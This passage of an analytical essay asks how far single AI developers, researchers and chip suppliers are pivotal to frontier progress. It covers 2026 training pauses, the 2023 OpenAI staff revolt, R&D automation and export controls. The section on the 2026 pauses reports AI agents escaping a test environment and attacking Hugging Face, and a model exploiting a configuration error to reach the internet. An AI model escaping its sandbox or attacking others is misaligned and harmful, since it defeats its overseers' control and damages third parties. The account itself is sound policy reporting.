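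The gap can predict the delay badly, as it did in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 174, 5 points above Astra's revised 169. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of more than four months, but it lasted eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The index covers only models that companies have made available for testing. OpenAI evidently had its next model almost ready, and Anthropic may have had another one in training. A removal test depends on the gap between models in development, which outsiders can't see.

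An equal score also doesn't make two models interchangeable. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back on many kinds of usefulness, and kept working mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An analyst using that index would have named Google, not OpenAI, as the developer next in line.

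The delay grows if more developers withdraw. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also puts the average gap at 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, and this is hard to reconcile with the four-month figure. Epoch also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Seven months would therefore be a first guess at the delay if all the American developers stopped.

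### Why the true delay could be longer or shorter

A follower's position today depends partly on what it has already learned from the leader. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the better one with its own reasoning model 130 days later, and other companies soon followed. Epoch estimates that models without this kind of reasoning were improving by only 6 points a year. If OpenAI's withdrawal had delayed the method by a year, the frontier might have been 8 points lower, or about seven months behind at the faster pace that followed. Nobody knows how long other companies would have needed to find the method themselves, but OpenAI's release showed them that it worked, which must have made it much easier to invest in.

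Even a small loss of speed makes the delay grow over time. Using the September scores, suppose the leader would have gained 14 points a year, but the follower gains only 12 once it has nobody to learn from. The leader would have reached 181 points in a year. The follower starts at 165 and needs 16 months to get there, so the delay grows from seven weeks to four months.

Hiring by rivals could shorten the delay. Researchers who leave a withdrawn developer take what they know with them, so a rival that hires them might catch up sooner than we would predict from its last model.

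The delay also depends on whether the withdrawing developer gives up its chips. By Epoch's median estimates for December 2025, the four other large American developers would have 40 percent more compute if they took over all of OpenAI's rented capacity. They would get much less if OpenAI stopped training new models but kept serving its customers.

A developer's withdrawal could slow down a rival that gained its customers but not its chips. Anthropic already has too little compute to meet demand. If it took on OpenAI's customers without also getting OpenAI's chips, it might have to take capacity away from research to serve them, though the extra revenue would pay for more chips later.

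Rivals might also change their plans after a developer withdraws. A rival that no longer fears being overtaken could spend longer testing its models, while one that sees a chance to take first place could hurry. Release dates don't show which response is more common. GPT-6.2 Astra might have appeared eight days after Fable 5.2 because OpenAI was reacting, or because that was when the model was ready.

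### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons. These partial stoppages are the closest thing to a real removal test on a frontier developer.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, dates its restart to 28 August. OpenAI also stopped some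 uses of its frontier models inside its research clusters and acknowledged "delays to frontier research".

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more testing because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It launched the model on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Between the attack and that launch, Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max. None of them beat the record that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, and the next developer to beat it was OpenAI.

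OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several routes to the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon just before it ended.

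OpenAI also gave up a finished model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI pulled it over alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as intended. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper and somewhat weaker model. Its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. By then Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic had taken the lead on Epoch's index.

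Anthropic held back less. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations with outside partners and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which its models practise tasks) for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause didn't stop it from shipping new models.

The best score kept rising throughout this period. It gained 5 points in the 67 days between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, compared with the 2.6 points expected at a rate of 14 points a year. This is weak evidence at best that one developer's pause doesn't delay the frontier.

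OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of its research, they would have set OpenAI back by about 1 point on the index at the usual pace, which is too small a difference for Epoch to detect reliably. Any effect might also take months to show, because the models companies released in November depended on research and training from well before then.

The comparison has no control group either. OpenAI paused because its models were misbehaving, and its rivals were having similar trouble. Anthropic paused the same summer, and Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Because several developers slowed down at once, nobody can separate the effect of OpenAI's pauses from that of the other slowdowns.

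Everyone also expected OpenAI to come back. The companies renting it chips had no reason to rent them to somebody else, and few customers or researchers would leave because of a two-week pause in training. The adjustments that matter most after a real withdrawal therefore hardly started. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra lasted longer but doesn't show those adjustments either, because OpenAI kept training while it held the model back.

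### Whether to stop alone

How much a developer can delay the frontier by pausing alone depends on its lead. Ignoring everyone else's reactions,

delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the developer's lead

A leader seven weeks ahead can pause for three weeks and delay the frontier by three weeks. If it pauses for six months, a rival overtakes it after seven weeks, and the rest of the pause delays only the leader itself. A developer in second place has no lead, so its pause does not delay the frontier. If the top two developers pause together, they can delay the frontier by at most the leader's lead over the third.

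Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable, now reflects this kind of reasoning. In an earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

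A developer has reason to make a pause conditional on having a lead. If it pauses without one, it gives up revenue and influence while companies that may be less careful keep advancing the frontier. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and each would then keep going even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

A developer can also find it hard to know whether it has a significant lead. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it appeared to be four months ahead based on the gap in scores, but a competitor caught up eight days later. If Anthropic had relied on the four-month estimate and paused for three months, it would have delayed the frontier by about a week.

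The other side of the dispute thinks this arithmetic leaves out the most important effect of stopping, its influence on other developers. Suppose a two-week pause by the leader raises the chance of a year-long pause by the whole industry by 5 percentage points. That adds an expected delay of 2.6 weeks (0.05 × 52), more than the delay from the leader's own pause. The 5 points are invented, and the dispute is about whether the real figure is closer to 5 or to zero. It could be negative if a pause encouraged rivals to hurry.

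Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to influence other developers without pausing first. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded. He pointed to Meta's delay of Muse and implied that companies could make such decisions without an industry-wide slowdown.

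Anthropic's example seems to have had some effect. Zvi reported later in the autumn that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. But OpenAI might have done so anyway. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to let outsiders in. The White House accord that six technology companies signed at the end of September also called for embedded evaluators. By Dahl's formula, Anthropic's power here is only the amount by which its commitment raised the probability that OpenAI would make one too.

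A developer also gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down. Since the essay, Google has released several Gemini models, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has set a new record with Fable 5.2. These releases show no sign that anyone has trained more slowly because of Amodei's argument.

The accord allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which may make the harder steps easier. Amodei then wrote a second essay on what legislation should include and what Anthropic had already done towards it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed it as a way to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so lower is better. A company can measure it during the first stage of training,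 months before a release. If several developers published it for the same texts, outsiders could estimate the gap between models still in development and would have a better chance of telling whether a pause had slowed anyone down.

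## Whether researchers hold power of their own

If a developer stops work, its researchers are free to join a rival. Researchers can also quit, without anyone's permission, when a developer wants to continue. Whether this makes them pivotal depends mostly on how many leave together and where they can go.

### Counting researchers

The oldest way to measure the concentration of AI talent is to look at who writes the papers. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, identified researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they worked. It treated these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of them, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Among roughly the top 2 percent, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China.

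Those papers predate ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed. Frontier developers also publish less about their best methods than they used to, so a count of papers misses many of the people they would least like to lose. Authorship is a more useful measure when a company still names its researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked into the backgrounds of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

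Job records, mostly from online profiles, cover people who don't publish, but job titles don't always show what people do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, gives the title "Member of Technical Staff" for both Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, and Anthropic's Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram.

Analysts can also track people's moves between employers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its hires for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. SignalFire uses this kind of data to help start-ups recruit, so it has an interest in making the data look informative. Its figures also cover far more people than the few who design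 frontier models.

Ratios like this can mislead when employers differ in size. Suppose 80 people leave a company of 3,000 for a company of 500, and 10 go the other way. The flow is eight to one, but the large company has lost 2.7 percent of its staff to the small one and the small one has lost 2 percent to the large one, so staff at the two companies are about equally willing to switch.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

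None of these counts measures what a laboratory would lose if a particular person left. Ordinary departures don't reveal this loss either, because people often quit when a project is already going badly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoids this problem by studying scientists who died suddenly.

They started with 10,349 eminent life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The 112 had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. For nearly all of these coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a similar scientist who had worked with a star who didn't die, matching them on career stage, past output and the history of the collaboration. The effect of the death is then

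effect = change in the bereaved coauthors' output − change in the matched scientists' output

Azoulay and colleagues measured output by the number of papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. After a star died, coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent. Part of the drop was papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers also fell, by about 5 percent. The loss became statistically significant only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. When the researchers assigned invented dates of death to the matched scientists' collaborators, they found no effect.

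The star's ideas seem to have mattered more than the star's connections. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most, while coauthors of stars with ties to grant committees lost no more than others. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) also finds that high-quality output falls significantly only among collaborators intellectually close to the person who died.

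A typical star had 47 coauthors, so a 5 percent loss in each coauthor's independent output would add up to the work of two or three coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

The effect on the field as a whole can be quite different. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star's death, outsiders published more in the star's field and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, reports an 8.6 percent rise in outsiders' articles. A star can therefore be hard for collaborators to replace without being pivotal to the field's progress.

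It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues left the effect on industrial firms for later work and cautioned that collaboration may work differently where science depends more on expensive equipment, as frontier AI does. The coauthors they studied mostly ran their own laboratories and had last published with the star an average of nine years before the death. An AI researcher who quits may be the only person who understands part of a training run in progress, so the damage could come much sooner. But the company keeps the code and can order somebody else to take over the work. The frontier as a whole may lose very little if the researcher joins a rival, because they keep working, unlike a scientist who dies.

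### What Meta's money bought

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. At the end of the month, Mark Zuckerberg listed 11 other recruits in a memo, most of them from OpenAI. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta's chief technology officer called misleading. One of the recruits, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the laboratory's chief scientist.

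If a lack of talent were the main thing keeping Meta from the frontier, its position should have improved a lot within a model generation or two. Seventeen months later, no Meta model is among the ten record-setting models in the earlier comparison, or among the first to match them. A chip shortage doesn't explain this very well, because Epoch AI's median estimates show Meta's laboratory using about five-sixths as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic took the lead in June 2026.

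OpenAI's performance after Meta hired away some of its researchers is a rough test of how much it depended on them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and set further records that December and the following April. Much of the work on GPT-5 was probably done before the researchers left, but this is less likely for the later models. OpenAI also raised pay to keep others from leaving, so some of the harm may have been financial.

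Meta might have been further behind without its new recruits, and their ideas may take longer to produce results. At least two researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks, which suggests that a large offer doesn't always keep a team together. The hiring contest is good evidence that a few researchers could demand enormous sums. It is weak evidence that any of them could advance the frontier, because companies will bid a great deal for someone who might bring forward a valuable product by a month, even if a competitor releases something just as good soon afterwards.

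### The OpenAI staff revolt

Employees have more power when they leave together. On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Talks about bringing him back failed over the weekend, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI research group.

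On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join that group unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the board.

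The threat depended on Microsoft, which, according to the letter, had assured the staff that there would be jobs for all of them. Without that offer, they would have had to find work separately, and the board could have waited to see how many left. Other technology companies were trying to recruit them, but Microsoft could put the whole team back to work because it owned the data centres that OpenAI used and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

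Microsoft needed the staff too, since its rights and data centres were less useful without people who knew how to build the next model. As a coalition, Microsoft and a large majority of the staff could threaten to replace OpenAI, but neither could do so alone.

The employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out much of what they expected to receive. The pending sale made them keen to restore the old management but also made leaving costly, and nobody found out how many would have left.

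The timing suggests that the threat mattered, because talks had failed before the letter and succeeded within two days of it. But Microsoft made its offer at almost the same moment, and investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to the staff.

The employee revolt settled who ran OpenAI, but it would have affected frontier AI development much less, even if everyone had left. The same people would have resumed the same kind of work at Microsoft, perhaps after some months of disruption.

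### A letter without a threat

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not call for an immediate slowdown. They also did not say what they would do if the government refused.

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* used here for the signatories' titles has 1,171 names, and Zvi counted 1,224 a day after publication. More people signed it than signed the OpenAI letter, but they worked at several companies, including Google and Meta, which each employ tens of thousands of people. Even if all the signatories had resigned, most of their colleagues would have stayed.

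Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so it is also a stretch to describe it as staff putting pressure on management. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

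A broad request probably attracted more signatures than a threat would have, but it gave the government little reason to act other than the signatories' expertise and the publicity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei called for regulation and a wider slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules.

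Adding a threat to leave would not have been simple. OpenAI's staff could threaten their board because another company was ready to employ them. Researchers who want to slow the whole frontier can't use the same threat, because they would still be advancing it if they moved to another frontier developer. They would have to stop this work altogether, and no company has a reason to pay them to do that.

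A single resignation can still attract attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and in the following days several company leaders urged a slower pace. Ghaffary says his departure added to public anxiety. But Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace AI development, so it is hard to tell how much difference Coxon made.

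### When AI does the research

Any power researchers have depends on the company's need for them, and AI is taking over more of their work. Anthropic tries to measure how much in its *Anthropic R&D Automation Index*. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

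Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the 26 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, based on Slack messages and other internal records. The index describes how the company does its work, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if people left. A task that Claude leads may still fail if nobody chooses the right problem or notices a bad result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more independent, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the speedup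 to AI, but Anthropic told METR that AI contributed more by helping people than by working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR also drew on surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them, though it had good reason to treat these cautiously. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey because its sample was small, because of how it framed its questions, and because people struggle to make such estimates accurately.

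For now, automation could make the remaining human work more important. Suppose AI takes over a share p of a project and does that part s times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI takes over 90 percent of the work and does it ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. The remaining tenth, done by people, then takes up more than half of the project's time. If those people worked at half speed, the project would take about 50 percent longer. Before automation, the same delay would have added 10 percent.

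By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a company in a hurry can review less. By August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors checked their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people.

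Automation should weaken a walkout once a small group can keep the laboratory running. If a company has N employees and needs any m of them to continue, at least N − m + 1 must leave to stop it. The table applies this formula to a company the size of OpenAI in 2023.

| Employees needed to continue | Departures needed to stop work | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 471 | 61% |
| 100 | 671 | 87% |
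| 30 | 741 | 96% |

A walkout by 700 people would stop the company in the first two cases but not in the third. Employees are not interchangeable, although the calculation treats them as if they were. If only five people could fix a failing training run, those five could stop it by leaving together, even if everyone else stayed.

Outsiders can't tell how close any developer is to the third row, or whether it has five such people. METR saw data on Anthropic's headcount and on how much progress the company attributed to particular staff. That data would be a good starting point for a removal test, but it isn't public. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

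Automation would also reduce what employees can take with them when they leave. In 2023, much of OpenAI's ability to build new models depended on what its staff knew, and Microsoft could have supplied most of the rest. If AI comes to do most of the research, more of that ability will stay on the company's servers, and staff who leave will need a new employer with models about as good as those they left.

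## What happened when access was cut off

Removal tests depend on guesses about how buyers and rivals would adjust. Real cutoffs show some of those adjustments, although suppliers rarely withdraw everything and other things change at the same time. The best-documented case is the effort by the United States and its allies to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

### AI chips for China

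In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. The chips Chinese customers could legally buy have changed repeatedly since then.

| Date | Change | What Nvidia could sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts the A100 and H100 | Versions with slower links between chips, such as the H800 |
| October 2023 | US restricts those versions too | The H20, with about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed |
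| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | No comparable AI chip |
| Summer 2025 | US allows the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue | The H20, but Beijing discourages buyers |
| January 2026 | US starts reviewing H200 sales case by case | The H200, but Beijing limits imports |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped its licensed shipments | The H200 on paper, but none in practice |

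Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the company had about 95 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls. With that share and β at 1, Clayton and colleagues' loss formula gives a rough prediction that a complete cutoff would reduce Chinese buyers' effective compute by 45 percent if σ is 6 and by 78 percent if σ is 3.

The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, which is 75 to 80 percent less than they would have owned if their share had matched that revenue share. If smugglers brought in as many chips as Epoch AI thinks plausible, the Chinese share was about 13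 percent and the shortfall was 35 to 48 percent.

These figures fit the formula, but the ranges are so wide that they would fit many others. The comparison also makes the doubtful assumption that Chinese companies would have matched the surge in American cloud spending after 2022, and it leaves out the chips they rent in other countries.

### Smuggling and permitted sales

Chinese companies' known stock of compute was only about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's estimates of how much compute was smuggled past the export controls range from a moderate amount to more than all legal sources combined.

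Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China show that a buyer's government can close a market that the seller's government has reopened. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. After the United States allowed sales again, Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

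Much the same happened with the H200, a far stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the American conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia sold to US customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but the checks on buyers were not always convincing. A New York Times investigation, reported in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, found no apparent activity at one approved company's address.

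Few chips arrived at first. A senior US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

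By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong could have increased Chinese companies' known stock by more than half.

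At the prices Epoch assumes, 600,000 chips would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales or the count is too high.

Nvidia then announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had left the previous week. It also notes that the day before the announcement, the US government had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

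A removal test run in 2022 would probably have shown the US government to be the actor that mattered. By 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips could legally reach a data centre in mainland China only if the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia all agreed. Each could block deliveries, which in Coleman's terms is a power to prevent of 1, but none could start them alone.

### Replacing the foundry and the machines

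Huawei's experience gives one estimate of how long it takes to replace TSMC. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. So it took about three years to replace one phone chip, using a generation of technology that TSMC had introduced in 2018.

AI chips are larger and harder to make without defects. Huawei also got many of its early AI processors by evading export controls. Outside analysts estimate that TSMC made 2 million to 3 million processor dies for an intermediary before discovering in 2024 that they were ending up in Huawei's chips. An analyst who counted Huawei's sales in those years as Chinese-made replacements for Nvidia chips would therefore have credited SMIC with dies that TSMC made.

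Output since then is uncertain. US officials said in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some analysts' estimates were several times as high. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Even if each 910C matched an H100, which it doesn't, the planned output for the full year would be less than a third of the TPU capacity Broadcom is estimated to have shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

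SMIC makes these chips with older lithography machines, which print each layer in several passes. The Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to restrict sales of the better machines of this kind, but ASML could ship many of them until January 2024, which gave Chinese factories plenty of time to stockpile them. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, up from 29 percent in 2023. The stockpile has kept SMIC expanding, so the controls have so far had less effect on its output than they would have had without warning.

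ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates are nine to eleven years after the cutoff, and mass production would take longer. An estimate of about a decade to replace ASML therefore looks right, or slightly optimistic.

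### Shortage or substitution

Chinese models have performed much better than China's share of compute would suggest. China has perhaps a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but it has trailed the United States by an average of only seven months since 2023. In 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

One reason is that following takes less compute than leading, since a follower knows which methods work and can train on a leader's outputs. A country also needs only one successful large training run to produce its best model. A shortage would show up sooner in the number of experiments a laboratory can run and the number of customers it can serve. The seven-month lag also doesn't measure the controls' effect, because without them Chinese developers might still have been behind or might have taken the lead.

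People who think the controls caused a lasting shortage can point to Chinese developers' statements and actions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers, rented capacity abroad and applied for hundreds of thousands of H200s, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were good enough.

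The other side argues that the controls gave China a reason to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. While Nvidia could sell freely, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy worse chips and rewrite their software. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that it would rather protect domestic suppliers than relieve the shortage quickly. But if those suppliers still need protection from a better Nvidia chip, they have not yet replaced it.

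An older policy provides better evidence on both claims. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials removed 18 of the 77 product categories in the draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the products left off the list.

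Affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. These firms also increased research spending by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many patent applications related to them.

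So the same controls can both cause a shortage and speed up substitution. But Liu and colleagues measured patents, and a patent application doesn't show that a firm can build a working machine. Their comparison is also imperfect, because officials chose which products to drop partly by how easily China could get them elsewhere. Firms that lost products with few alternatives would have had more reason to do research.

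The dispute over AI chips is mostly about timing. Epoch estimates that output outside China is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If Chinese output grows more slowly than that, the gap in compute will keep widening even as Chinese suppliers win their home market. The controls could then look successful in 2028 but counterproductive in 2035, when China might have a supply chain that other countries can't cut off.

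### Photoresist, magnets and car chips

Three other disputes provide shorter tests. The table gives approximate shares and the residual supply index, assuming that buyers needed everything the market produced.

| Restricted product | Supplier's share | Index | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist, Japan to South Korea, 2019 | 92% | 0.08 | No known halt in chip production |
| Hydrogen fluoride, Japan to South Korea, 2019 | 44% | 0.56 | No known halt in chip production |
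| Rare-earth magnets, China to the world, 2025 | 90% | 0.10 | Some car plants stopped for days |
| Basic car chips, Nexperia, 2025 | 40% | 0.60 | Honda and others cut production |

All four indices are well below 1, so every supplier counts as pivotal. The index is a poor guide to what happened after access was cut off. Hydrogen fluoride and Nexperia's chips have almost the same index, but only the loss of the chips stopped factories.

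In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. They included photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print a pattern, and hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon. Japan cited security concerns, but the decision followed South Korean court rulings on forced labour under Japanese colonial rule.

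Japanese shipments of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea stopped almost completely for a time. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks, tried other suppliers and approved more Korean-made material. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to about 8 percent in 2022, and Japanese producers never recovered most of the business. Weak memory sales in 2019 also helped the Korean companies, because a small loss of output would have cost them less than usual.

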